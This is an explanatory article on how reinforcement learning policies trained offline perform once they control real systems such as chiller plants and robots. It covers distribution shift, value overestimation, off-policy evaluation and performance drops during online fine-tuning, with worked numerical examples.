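# Policies Trained Offline in Their First Weeks of Live Operation: Performance Drops, Safety Violations and Safeguards

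## What happens when a policy trained offline takes control

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by acting, receiving a numerical score for the result, and adjusting. The program learns a policy, which is a rule, usually a neural network, that maps what a system observes to what it does. Bad early attempts are harmless in a video game but can do serious damage in a hospital's heating system or a car, so engineers often train the policy offline, on recorded data or in a simulator, before connecting it to the real machine.

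In the first weeks after that connection, the policy meets conditions that were missing from its training, and its results may be worse than forecast. They may fall further if it goes on learning, and the machine may cross safety limits more often than it did under the old controller. It is hard to say how common these problems are, partly because few policies reach live operation. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and cooling control, cites an earlier count by Wang and Hong in which only 11% of reinforcement learning studies had reached a real building.

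### The basic terms, in one cooling plant

Chiller plants cool many large buildings. Chillers make cold water, pumps circulate it through the building, and cooling towers release the collected heat outdoors. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) used a learned policy to control two such plants. This section uses their set-up to explain all the basic terms.

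The *state* is the set of measurements the policy uses to make a decision. The team chose 50 of the 176 available, including temperatures, water flow rates and whether each machine was on. The *action* is what the policy decides. Every five minutes, it chooses 12 settings, such as the target water temperature for each chiller and the number of pumps to run. The *reward* is the score for that five-minute step. Here it is the negative of the energy the plant used during the step, so using less energy gives a higher score.

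A single step's reward is a poor guide. Switching a chiller off saves energy immediately, but the plant had a rule against cycling chillers more than once every two hours, so a good decision depends on whether the remaining machines can carry the load until then. Reinforcement learning therefore aims at the *return*, the sum of rewards over a run, often with later rewards counted for less. Wang, White and White (2025), in *Fine-Tuning without Performance Degradation*, write it as

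G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …

where r is the reward at each step and γ, the discount factor, is at least 0 and below 1. With γ = 0.99 and one step every five minutes, a reward just under six hours away counts half as much as the next one. Luo and colleagues skipped the discounting and looked only 15 minutes ahead. A fixed horizon, they note, is easier for facility managers to understand.

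A *value function*, or Q-function, written Q(s, a), is a learned estimate of the return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Every five minutes, the plant's control program generated up to 100,000 candidate actions, discarded those it predicted would break a limit, and usually sent the plant the remaining action with the highest Q-value. Errors in Q therefore directly affected the chiller settings.

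There were 59 limits on the actions and 24 on the sensor readings. A *constraint violation* occurs whenever an action or a measured quantity passes such a limit. A program can enforce the limits on actions by never sending a forbidden setting, but it cannot guarantee that the supply water will stay below 45°F for the next 15 minutes, because the water temperature also depends on the weather and the building.

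### Two ways to train, two ways to go live

Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of the plant, so they started from less than a year of logs from the existing controller, a set of hand-written rules. That controller was both the *behaviour policy*, meaning the source of the data, and the *incumbent controller*, meaning the one the new policy replaces. In a building the same controller usually plays both roles, but a robot arm might learn from recordings of a person and then replace a conventional program.

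The rules behind these logs repeatedly produced the same choices, so the logs contain little evidence about any other choice. Once the new policy starts choosing actions, the resulting mismatch between its training data and live situations (*distribution shift*) causes errors.

Researchers usually use "offline reinforcement learning" to mean only training on previously collected data. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines it as a data-driven form of the reinforcement learning problem and distinguishes it from "off-policy" learning, in which an algorithm can use another policy's data but often keeps collecting its own. In the wider sense, offline training also includes training in a simulator, because the policy has still never acted on the real system.

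Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a physics-based simulator of a data centre's geometry, materials and equipment. Training starts from a state in the historical record. The program samples possible actions, the simulator predicts the next state and reward for each, and the state-action pairs with the best rewards become the training set for the next version of the policy. The engineers trained the policy in simulation because learning on a live data centre could breach service requirements or overheat the hardware. Simulation also let them train on conditions that had never occurred at the site.

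How far to trust a simulator is disputed. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a cooling policy entirely on logs. They argued that simulators of server rooms have unavoidably large errors, which leave policies trained in them hardly deployable. Meta's experience counts against the strong form of that claim. The company began a live pilot in 2021 and has since extended the method to the air-cooled data centres in its fleet, according to its *Closed-Loop Cooling Explained* (2026). But the pilot policy set only the supply airflow, while Zhan and colleagues had to choose fan speeds and valve openings for up to 11 cooling units at once, so Meta's success does not show that a policy trained in a simulator would work on their harder problem.

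Once the policy goes live, the operator must also choose whether to freeze it or let it keep learning from the data it gathers while it acts, which is called *online fine-tuning*. Zhan and colleagues kept their policy frozen through a 14-day run. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day and let it try a promising but uncertain action about 5% of the time. Even a frozen policy can perform worse over time, because heat exchangers clog and sensors drift.

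### Three different drops

Someone who reports that a policy "dropped" after going live may mean any of three things, and each has its own reference point.

One kind of performance drop is a shortfall against the forecast. Before deployment, engineers estimate the policy's return from the value function or from simulator runs. The drop is the difference between that estimate and the return measured in live operation. It can be large even when the policy is an improvement. In a hypothetical case where a simulator predicts a 20% energy saving and the building records 12%, the policy has dropped eight percentage points but is still better than the one it replaced.

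Live and simulated results can be subtracted to measure a performance drop only if both use the same baseline, and published results do not always do so. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* covers a policy by Silvestri and colleagues that, in simulation, matched the temperature control of an idealised model-based controller while using 29% more energy. In the real building, over a two-month cooling season, it controlled temperature 68% better than the best rule-based controller without using more energy. The policy may have performed better live than in simulation, but these figures cannot show this because each compares it with a different controller.

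A fall can also come later, when training resumes. The reference point is then the policy's own live performance before anyone changed it. Wang and colleagues run the frozen policy in the environment to get its return p₀, record the returns p₁, p₂, … during fine-tuning, and compute

degradation = (min(p₁, p₂, …) − p₀) / p₀

A policy that earned 80 when frozen and fell to 20 at its worst scores −0.75. This measure is harsh because it uses the minimum, and the worst of several hundred noisy results will usually be below p₀ even if the policy has not changed. The formula also assumes positive returns. With the cooling plant's reward, p₀ is negative, so a decline in performance gives a positive score.

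*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Ni and colleagues, 2025) measures the largest drop during fine-tuning from either the frozen policy's return or the average return in the recorded data, whichever is higher. If the logs average 75, the frozen policy earns 60, and the low point of fine-tuning is 50, the drop is 25 by this measure but only 10 from the frozen policy. For a building owner, the 25 seems more relevant, since the average in the logs is roughly what the existing controller was already achieving.

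Neither figure shows how long the trouble lasts. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "unlearning", a drop in performance at the start of fine-tuning from which the policy may recover, from "forgetting", damage so severe that recovery becomes nearly impossible.

A new policy may break safety limits more often than the incumbent did, whether it is frozen or still learning. The fair comparison is with the incumbent's violation rate in similar weather and under a similar load, rather than with zero violations. Luo and colleagues found that the old controller also broke the limits they had written down for the new one, in part because some of those limits were too tight. Zhan and colleagues measure the rate as the share of time steps at which the air supplied to the servers is over its temperature threshold.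 That rate can rise while energy use falls. In their test room, some of the rival methods used less energy but let the air get too warm.

### Weeks are a number of decisions

People report all of this in days and weeks, but how much experience a policy gets depends on how many decisions it makes. A policy that controls a plant and acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. The walking robot in *A Walk in the Park* (Smith, Kostrikov and Levine, 2022) acted 20 times a second, so it made 288 decisions in under 15 seconds. It learned to walk from scratch in about 20,000 decisions, or about 17 minutes of experience, while the plant's policy would need 69 days to make that many.

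The same conversion between steps and time affects how to interpret research results. Zhou and colleagues start fine-tuning with 5,000 steps in which the frozen policy only collects data. These steps take about four minutes at the robot's pace but would take 17 days at the plant's. Facility managers expected the policy of Luo and colleagues to match the old controller within a few weeks, and the policy makes about 6,000 decisions in three weeks.

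The number of decisions is also an imperfect measure of how much live experience a policy has had. Readings taken five minutes apart in the same building are nearly identical, and a policy that has run only in April has not encountered a July heatwave, however many decisions it has made. A plant's first month, which may involve only as many decisions as a robot can make within minutes, is therefore a small sample from a narrow part of the year.

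### Adding up the harm

Counting decisions makes it possible to put a figure on the cost of the handover:

excess harm = decisions exposed × excess violation rate × harm per violation, summed over time

The decisions exposed are the new policy's decisions that take effect. The excess violation rate is the new policy's violation rate minus the incumbent's. Harm per violation can be measured in money, spoiled product, injuries or another suitable unit. All three can change from day to day, so the formula sums over days.

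Consider a running example with invented numbers. A cooling plant makes 288 decisions a day. The incumbent violates a temperature limit on 0.1% of them. The new policy violates it on 1% of them during its first 30 days of control, and on 0.1% after that. The excess rate in the first 30 days is 0.9%, or 0.009, so the excess is

288 × 30 × 0.009 ≈ 78 violations

The incumbent would have caused about 9 in those 30 days, and the new policy causes about 86. From day 31 the excess is zero. Only days when the new policy is in control count toward the 30. If it runs the plant every other day and improves only through its own experience, the bad period lasts 60 calendar days and the total excess is still 78.

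A comparison of the two controllers in the third month would find them equally safe. Averaged over the first year, the new policy's violation rate is 0.17% against the incumbent's 0.1%, which largely obscures a month at ten times the normal rate. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) shows the same measurement problem in simulated robots by adding up how far each training method exceeded its safety budget over the whole of training. On a task in which a humanoid had to keep to a speed limit, all the methods tracked finished within budget, but all except one had exceeded it earlier in training.

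Their measure counts time spent under a fixed budget as zero, so good weeks never offset bad ones. In the excess-harm sum, good weeks can offset bad ones. If the invented policy settled at half the incumbent's rate after day 30, it would offset its 78 extra violations in 540 days. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm, because later improvements make up for a high electricity bill better than for an injury.

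Harm per violation is also the easiest factor to leave out, and the figure of 78 omits it by counting every violation equally. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object that the usual summed cost treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. They propose also tracking the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps. In the invented plant, the 78 violations could be separate five-minute excursions of a fraction of a degree, which nobody in the building would notice, or one stretch of six and a half hours on a hot day.

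## Why live results fall short of the offline estimate

A frozen policy trained on recorded data can fall short of its forecast even when the weather and load resemble those in the logs. Part of the shortfall comes from the policy's mistakes. A small mistake takes the plant into a situation the logs never covered, and more mistakes follow. The rest comes from the forecast, which is often too high because training and selection both favour whatever the value function overestimates.

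### One mistake leads to others

The simplest way to learn from logs is *behaviour cloning*, in which a network is trained to reproduce the recorded action in each recorded state, without using the rewards. It may look nearly perfect on held-out logs. But those logs contain only states that resulted from the original controller's decisions, and in live operation the network's own decisions affect which states come next. After one wrong valve setting, a room may reach a temperature that the original controller never allowed. The network has no example of what to do there, so a second mistake is more likely than the first was.

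Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a limit on the damage. Let ε be the average probability per step that the copy disagrees with the original controller, measured on states from the original's own runs. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

J(copy) ≤ J(original) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost can be as high as 10. If each mistake cost only the step on which it happened, the extra would be at most Tε = 0.1.

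The factor of 100 between those figures comes from a worst-case assumption. The chance of at least one mistake in 100 steps is about 10%, and the proof assumes the full loss of 1 at every step after the first mistake. If mistakes are equally likely at every step, about half the run remains after the first mistake on average, and the extra loss is about 5. It reaches 10 only if all the risk falls on the first step, which gives a 10% chance of a loss of 1 at each of the 100 steps.

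The bound is loose when the system recovers from mistakes. If it returns to familiar states within k steps of a mistake, the performance loss is at most roughly kTε, or 0.5 for k = 5. Recovery time varies even within one plant. A slightly wrong water temperature may matter for a few decisions, but wrongly switching off a chiller could matter for 24 because of the cooling plant's two-hour rule on cycling chillers. The bound is also loose when the disagreement is harmless, as when the copy starts another, identical pump. It is almost uninformative for a policy trained to beat the original controller, because that policy is meant to choose different actions, which makes ε large. Such a policy can still drift into unfamiliar states.

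Losses of this kind occur on real robots. Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware*, recorded expert policies on six three-armed robots that either pushed a cube to a target or lifted it into a set position and orientation. They trained new policies on 16 hours of pushing and 20 hours of lifting, then ran them on the same kind of robot. The cloned policies fell short of the expert's success rate, which is the natural forecast for a copy. In pushing, the expert succeeded 92% of the time and the cloned policy 74%. In lifting, the figures were 66% and 27%.

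A lifting run lasts 1,500 decisions, twice as many as a pushing run, and dropping the cube often loses all progress. The larger loss in lifting is therefore consistent with compounding error, though lifting is also harder in other ways. The best method tested, which mainly copies the recorded actions that its value function rates highly, reached 57% in lifting. With default settings, every other method stayed below 30%. The gaps were smaller in a simulated version of the task. Doubling the simulated sensor noise reduced success only slightly, so noise alone does not explain the difference. The team suspects that complex contact forces and flexing in the robot's fingertips and limbs contribute to it.

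In lifting, the best method succeeded 38% of the time when trained on half of the real expert runs, and 17% after the team added an equal number of runs from a weaker, noisier policy. The same addition did no harm in pushing. A plant whose logs mix several operators' habits could see either result.

### The best-looking action is usually overrated

A policy that aims for a high return prefers actions with high Q-values, and this creates an error even when the Q-values are right on average. Suppose 20 actions are all worth 10, and the estimates scatter around 10 with a standard deviation of 2. The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed errors averages about 1.87 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages

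10 + 1.87 × 2 ≈ 13.7

The policy takes that action and gets 10. The gap widens with more options, and the same calculation gives nearly 19 for the 100,000 candidates that Luo and colleagues' control program could generate at each step. The true inflation would be smaller, because one network tends to make similar errors on similar actions.

Training can then spread the error. Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, explain the mechanism for chemical plants. A standard algorithm adjusts Q(s, a) towards the target

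r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the next state and the maximum runs over all possible next actions a′. If one of those actions has an inflated value, the inflation passes into the estimate for the state before it, and from there to the state before that. In the worst case an excess of 3.7 enters at every step, and with γ = 0.99 the total approaches 370, for actions worth 10.

A policy learning live would eventually try the overrated action, receive 10 and correct its estimate, but a policy trained only on fixed logs cannot. According to *Design from Policies* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), repeatedly estimating values and improving the policy pushes it towards actions that are absent from the data and whose estimated values are too high. Durkin and colleagues add that the usual stabilising techniques from live learning, and even vast amounts of data, reduce the overestimation only slightly.

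### How pessimism helps, and what it costs

Estimates are least reliable for actions that rarely appear in the logs, so those actions are the most likely to rank highest by luck. Pessimistic training lowers their estimated values. For example, if a familiar action has an estimated value of 10.2 with a standard error of 0.2, and an untried one has an estimated value of 13 with a standard error of 3, subtracting two standard errors gives 9.8 and 7, so the policy picks the familiar action. If the untried action really was worth 13, the plant misses the improvement. When all the estimates are equally uncertain, as in the example with 20 actions, the subtraction brings the forecast closer to the truth but doesn't change which action the policy picks.

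In practice, few algorithms compute a standard error for each action. *Conservative Q-learning* changes the training objective to lower the Q-values of actions the logs do not support. *TD3+BC* instead penalises the policy for moving away from the recorded action. *Implicit Q-learning* never evaluates an action that is missing from the logs. It learns a value for each state by penalising underestimates more heavily than overestimates. With its parameter τ at 0.9, an underestimate counts nine times as much as an equal overestimate, so the value settles near that of the better recorded actions. Even so, policies trained by behaviour cloning and implicit Q-learning both settled slightly off target in Durkin and colleagues' simulated polymer reactor.

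Pessimism therefore makes the policy depend on what the logs cover. Zhang and Sinclair (2026) review the theory in *Offline-Online Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture MDPs* and explain that early results required logs that explored every state and action, while more recent ones need coverage only of what the best policy would do. With good coverage, in the linear models closest to their own, the gap from the best policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√M, where M is the number of samples, so four times as much data halves the gap.

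Plant logs seldom cover a wide range of actions. Qin, Zhang and colleagues trained seven methods on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 recorded runs from the 2022 version of *NeoRL*, a set of simulated tasks with deliberately narrow data. Five methods improved when the data grew from 100 to 1,000 runs, but only three improved when it grew to 10,000. More logs add little if the controller keeps making the same choices. The team also reported that, on a simulated walking task, conservative Q-learning beat the recorded behaviour by 64 points on D4RL, an older benchmark with more varied recordings, but by only 14 on *NeoRL*. Training on an ordinary plant's logs will probably produce a smaller gain than the one on D4RL.

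Results were even less encouraging in the sequel, *NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025), which tested nine methods on seven simulated tasks with features such as delays, outside disturbances and safety limits. On its scale, random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. No method beat the recorded data by 5 points on more than half of the tasks. On a task that simulates insulin dosing, the data and TD3+BC both scored 74, while conservative Q-learning scored 11. Both methods are pessimistic, so choosing a method because it is pessimistic gives a plant owner little protection.

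Newer methods do better. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) reports the best result on four of the seven *NeoRL-2* datasets and the highest total. Explicit pessimism may not be necessary. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), a method without it averaged 64.7 on the *NeoRL* locomotion tasks, ahead of conservative Q-learning at 56.1 but behind the best conservative method at 73.3.

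### Estimating the return without running the policy

Before launch, the operator wants a forecast of the policy's return based only on logs from another controller. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*.

One approach, *importance weighting*, reuses the recorded returns but gives more weight to runs that the new policy would have been likely to produce. The weight of a run is

w = ∏ₜ π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_b(aₜ | sₜ)

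where π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action and π_b is the behaviour policy's. The forecast is the average of w times the return. Suppose the old controller chose between pumps A and B by a coin toss at each step, while the new policy always picks A. Every recorded A contributes a factor of 2 and every recorded B a factor of 0. Over ten steps, only one run in 1,024 keeps any weight, and that run counts 1,024 times. The method is right on average, but any single forecast depends on a handful of runs. A common variant, *weighted importance sampling*, divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of runs, which makes the forecast steadier at the price of some bias.

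The length of the horizon matters a great deal. Suppose a new policy always makes the same choice in a given state and matches the recorded action 95% of the time. If the matches are independent, in a plant that acts every five minutes the policy will match the logs completely in 86% of 15-minute stretches and 54% of one-hour stretches. It will match a whole day of 288 decisions only about once in 2.6 million days, so a year of logs will almost certainly contain no complete match. Luo and colleagues' 15-minute horizon would help with this. But if the old controller always picked pump B, shortening the horizon doesn't help, because the logs contain no evidence about pump A.

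*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids the product of ratios by training a new Q-function for the finished policy. For each recorded step, it computes the target r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)), where π(s′) is the policy's action in the next state. It fits Q to these targets, recomputes the targets with the new Q, and repeats. The forecast is the average Q-value of the policy's first action over the recorded starting states.

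The target contains no maximum, so the evaluation does not itself select overestimated actions. It still needs a value for π(s′), which may be an action that is not in the logs, and the network then has to extrapolate. The resulting errors also accumulate over rounds of fitting. If each round is off by at most δ, the forecast can be off by as much as δ / (1 − γ). A δ of 0.1 therefore allows an error of up to 1 with γ = 0.9 and up to 10 with γ = 0.99. δ is larger when the policy is far from the old controller, and a long horizon (γ close to 1) multiplies it.

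Engineers can also train a model of the plant on the logs and run candidates inside it. Coblin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL*, tested such models on sensor logs recorded once a second at a water treatment plant in Alberta. Their neural networks tended to collapse after 50 to 100 steps, or under two minutes of plant time. Models that looked up the most similar recorded moments and continued from there produced realistic pressure traces for 30,000 steps, or over eight hours. They also mostly preserved the ranking of the training settings being compared.

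This is promising, but the task was to predict sensor readings. The program under test took no actions, and the team checked its choices against replayed logs. Ranking controllers is harder because a model built from recorded moments has no data on what follows an action that no one took.

### Offline scores beside live ones

The *NeoRL* experiments compared offline estimates with the results of running the same policies "live" in simulators. For the first version of the benchmark, Qin, Gao and colleagues (2021) used fitted Q evaluation on nine variants of a two-legged walking task. Each variant had hundreds of candidate policies from different algorithms, settings and stages of training. The team ran the candidates in the simulator to measure their true returns, then rescaled these so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best 1.

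For candidate policies from the second half of training, the average rank correlation between offline estimates and true scores was −0.005, about what a random ordering would give. The policy with the highest offline estimate had an average true score of 0.091, compared with 0.430 for a policy picked at random. Running the five policies with the highest estimates and keeping the best would have raised the average only to 0.334.

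Choosing the top policy from a useless ranking should work about as well as choosing at random, so the top choice must have been bad for another reason. Policy selection probably has the same problem as the choice among 20 actions. The candidates that differ most from the logged behavior have the least reliable estimates, and some of those estimates are far too high. This can happen even when the overall ranking is decent. On one version of the task, the rank correlation was 0.34, but the top choice scored 0.009.

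In the 2022 version, Qin and colleagues tested how the way a policy is chosen affects its comparison with the incumbent controller. They trained policies on 52 tasks. For each method and task, they chose one policy by running the candidates, then repeated the choice using each of two offline estimates. They ranked ten entries on every task, including the incumbent, and a lower average rank is better.

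| Entry | Chosen by live runs | Chosen by fitted Q evaluation | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Q-learning | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Incumbent controller | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |

The incumbent controller is the same in all three columns, so its rank improves because the other policies get worse. Conservative Q-learning is clearly the best entry with live selection, but it ranks behind the incumbent it was meant to replace with offline selection, which is all that many operators have before launch. The offline estimates were unreliable, giving very different values to some policies with similarly poor returns and similar values to some policies with very different returns.

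A good score can also mislead when it is compared with the wrong baseline. *NeoRL* added noise to the incumbent's actions while recording, which lowered the average return in the data. On one hopping task, the recorded runs averaged 1,551, the incumbent without noise earned 2,294, and a policy trained with conservative Q-learning earned 2,207. The new policy beat the average in its data by 42% but earned less than the incumbent. Logs from a controller that ran without added noise would not have this problem.

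Offline selection sometimes works. *A Workflow for Offline Model-Free Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives rules for tuning conservative methods without live trials, and tuning by these rules produced effective policies for three tasks on two real robots. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, and ranks candidate policies by the average value their own Q-functions assign. In simulation, the four top-ranked candidates kept buses more regular than a policy trained online, for given limits on holding time. Both tests are narrower than *NeoRL*'s, since the first covers only one family of methods and the second only one application. Gao and colleagues judged offline evaluation too unstable to use and tested their candidates only by running them.

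### Letting live trials decide

*A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica and colleagues, 2025) reports that many papers on offline methods tune their settings by running policies in the target environment, often without saying how many runs this took. The published score is then the best of the live results, so an operator who trains and deploys a single policy should expect a score closer to the typical result.

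Jackson and colleagues propose stating how many live trials are used to choose a policy. They train 20 policies with a method, draw eight at random and use a selection rule to divide a fixed number of trial runs among them, favouring policies that have done well so far or have seldom been tried. After each trial, they record the true average return of the policy that currently ranks best. This shows how well a method performs when its users can make a given number of live runs, such as five or fifty.

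*Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection* (2025) finds the usual offline criteria inadequate for choosing among learned models and proposes using a small amount of live interaction instead. Bozkurt, Xu and colleagues (2026) also work with limited live interaction in *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*.

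Even a small number of live tests can take a long time in a building. Suppose eight candidate policies use exactly the same amount of energy, and changes in weather and occupancy give a one-day measurement a standard deviation of 5%. After one day each, the policy with the best result will look about 7% better than it is, on average, because the largest of eight random errors averages 1.42 standard deviations. Testing each policy for 25 days would reduce this error to 1.4%, but it would take 200 days, and an unproven policy would control the building throughout.

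## Why performance drops when learning resumes

When a policy trained offline begins online fine-tuning, its performance often falls at first, sometimes to almost nothing, and it may need thousands of decisions to recover. This happens even though fine-tuning should help, because live experience can correct the values of actions that were overrated during offline training. Several research groups have reproduced the drop, but they disagree about whether it starts in the value function or in the policy.

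### One round of fine-tuning

Most of the methods in this section train two networks, a policy and a value function Q. During fine-tuning, the policy acts with some randomness, so it sometimes tries something new. The program stores the state s, the action a, the reward r and the next state s′. It then moves Q(s, a) towards the *temporal-difference target*

y = r + γ Q(s′, a′)

where a′ is the action the current policy would take in s′. Finally, it adjusts the policy towards actions with higher Q-values, and the cycle repeats.

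Only the reward r in the target is measured, and the other term is the value function's own estimate of all later rewards. If a plant earned the same reward at every step, then with γ = 0.99 the measured part would be 1% of the target. A wrong estimate can therefore persist through many rounds of real experience.

Conservative Q-learning adds a penalty to this procedure. During offline training, it chooses Q to minimise

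α ( E[Q(s, a_π)] − E[Q(s, a_D)] ) + ½ E[(Q(s, a_D) − y)²]

where E is an average over the recorded states, a_π is an action the policy would choose, a_D is the recorded action, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The squared term fits Q to the targets. The part in brackets lowers the values of the actions the policy prefers and raises the values of the recorded ones. If the policy prefers exactly the recorded actions, the two effects cancel. If it prefers actions that are missing from the logs, their values sink.

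### Values on the wrong scale

The penalty doesn't limit how far the learned values can fall below the true ones. This does no harm while the policy is frozen, because subtracting 8 from every action's value doesn't change how the actions rank. Fine-tuning then mixes these low values with new ones learned from real rewards.

Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Cal-QL*, explain how pessimistic value estimates can make a good policy worse. Suppose the pretrained policy takes an action whose true value is 10, but pessimistic training has left its estimated value at 2. During fine-tuning, the policy tries a worse action, whose value is correctly estimated at 5. Since 5 is more than 2, the policy switches to the worse action and loses half its return.

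New experience also raises the good action's estimate, which will eventually approach 10. But the estimates change gradually, and at different times in different states. Once the policy favours the worse action, it takes the good one less often, which slows the correction.

Nakamoto and colleagues observed this pattern in a simulated robot arm that had to pick up and place an object using camera images, with a second object as a distraction. Four offline methods each reached a normalised return of about 0.5. When fine-tuning began, the policy trained with conservative Q-learning lost much of its performance, while its average Q-value jumped. Its performance recovered as the Q-values moved into their true range. The other three methods improved slowly.

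The team's remedy is to keep the learned values at or above those of a reference policy, normally the behaviour policy. They call a value function *calibrated* if, in every recorded state, the average Q-value of the policy's actions is at least V(s), the return the reference policy really earns from that state. To achieve this, they replace Q(s, a_π) in the penalty with

max( Q(s, a_π), V(s) )

If the behaviour policy earns 6, the penalty pushes the value of the good action down only as far as 6. Below 6, the maximum is the constant 6, so lowering Q further does not reduce the penalty. When the policy later tries the action worth 5, it does not switch to that action, because 5 is less than 6.

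An action worth 7 would still win that comparison, so the policy could fall from 10 to 7. Calibration protects it only against actions worse than the behaviour policy. That would still be valuable in a plant whose logs come from the old controller, because it would keep the policy from replacing a good action with one that performs worse than that controller. The protection is imperfect because no one can guarantee that the condition holds in every state when a neural network estimates the values. It also requires a good estimate of V(s). Nakamoto and colleagues could add up the recorded rewards to the end of each run, but a continuously operating plant has no such end, so its engineers would have to fit an estimate.

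### The downward spiral

Nakamoto and colleagues kept training on the recorded data alongside the new data. When Zhou and colleagues removed the recorded data, even a calibrated value function did not prevent the drop. Their explanation is that the first live runs lead to states and actions that the recorded data did not cover, and that pessimistic training has given these low values. The low values then enter the temporal-difference targets for the new data.

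Suppose a plant earns a reward of 1 at every step and γ = 0.9, so every state is truly worth 10. The policy reaches an unfamiliar state with an estimated value of 2. The target for the step leading there is

1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

and the target for the step before that becomes 1 + 0.9 × 2.8 = 3.52. The underestimate shrinks from 8 to 7.2 to 6.48 as it passes backwards, but it reaches states whose values were correct. With γ = 0.99, it shrinks far more slowly, so one badly underrated state can distort the values of states hours earlier in the plant's day.

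The error shrinks at each step, so real rewards would eventually correct it, but a pessimistic algorithm that keeps running during fine-tuning interferes. The live data contain few actions at first, so the algorithm penalizes most actions as unfamiliar and keeps lowering their values, which lowers the next targets too. Zhou and colleagues call this a "downward spiral". In their runs, the values recovered, but only after the policy had changed.

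This seems to contradict Nakamoto and colleagues, who saw Q-values rise sharply when fine-tuning began. Part of the difference probably comes from whether fine-tuning still uses the recorded data. Including those data in every batch gives the value function many known rewards to learn from, while leaving them out makes it depend on a few live runs and its own low estimates.

The clearest demonstration used *kitchen-partial*, a simulated task in which a robot arm must open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch and slide a cabinet door. When training still included the recorded data, fine-tuning worked as intended for conservative Q-learning, implicit Q-learning and the calibrated method. Without that data, the success rates of conservative and implicit Q-learning immediately fell to nearly 0% and never recovered during the experiment. The calibrated method's performance dipped and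 then improved, but it had difficulty exceeding its starting level.

In Zhou and colleagues' terms, all three methods showed *unlearning*, and the two that never recovered also showed *forgetting*. They consider some unlearning unavoidable in tasks where a tiny change in action greatly changes the return. Forgetting is worse because it wastes all the offline training.

They then trained the calibrated method with 0%, 5%, 10% and 25% recorded data in each batch. With less recorded data, performance dropped more and the Q-values for the recorded situations drifted further. Errors on the recorded data also grew, but errors on live data stayed small in all four cases. An engineer who monitored only how well the value function fitted the latest plant data would therefore have no warning that it was losing what it had learned from the logs.

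### Evidence that the policy is also at fault

*ANCHOR* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a shifting value function causes the collapse by penalising changes to the offline Q-values during fine-tuning. The penalty slowed the shift, but success rates still collapsed. Measures based on Q-values also did not reliably predict which runs would collapse.

Cho and colleagues also confirmed that removing recorded data often causes a sharp early drop in performance with conservative Q-learning. They could not reliably prevent it by changing the learning rate, the network size, how often the value function was updated, or the length of a warm-up period in which the frozen policy gathers data. Adjusting the calibrated penalty helped in two maze tasks but not consistently elsewhere. Keeping the policy close to its pretrained version early in fine-tuning did reduce the drop. They do not rule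 out a faulty value function as a contributing cause, and they ran all their experiments in simulation.

An older experiment suggests why freezing the value function would not help. In *Actor-Critic Alignment for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and Zhang (2023) trained a simulated one-legged robot, Hopper, on data from a moderately good policy. They then froze the value function and updated only the policy, using states recorded from a random policy. Performance fell below its offline level within 10,000 updates because the value function's rankings of actions in unfamiliar states were wrong and the policy followed them.

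Yu and Zhang attribute the drop to overestimated values for unfamiliar actions, the opposite of the error in the downward spiral. Either error can make a policy worse, because a bad action can outrank a good one if its own value is overestimated or the good action's value is underestimated. Performance also dropped in their experiment with conservative Q-learning, so pessimistic training had not removed the problem.

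Behaviour cloning, which many offline methods include to preserve good behaviour, can also cause a policy to lose it. If cloning continues after the recorded data are no longer available, the policy starts copying its own recent actions instead. Useful actions it has not taken lately become less likely, so the new data become less varied and the value function has fewer chances to learn that those actions are good.

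Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026), in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, tested this on 35 simulated tasks with three methods. Continued cloning on new data alone led to collapse, and making the cloning term ten times weaker or stronger did not help. On a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes, policies reached 85% success after a million live steps if cloning stopped as soon as fine-tuning began, and 40% if it never stopped. For a four-legged robot that plays football, the figures were 71% and 19%. These policies could represent several good actions in the same state. With simpler policies built around a single preferred action, performance collapsed even without cloning, so stopping cloning does not prevent collapse in every type of policy.

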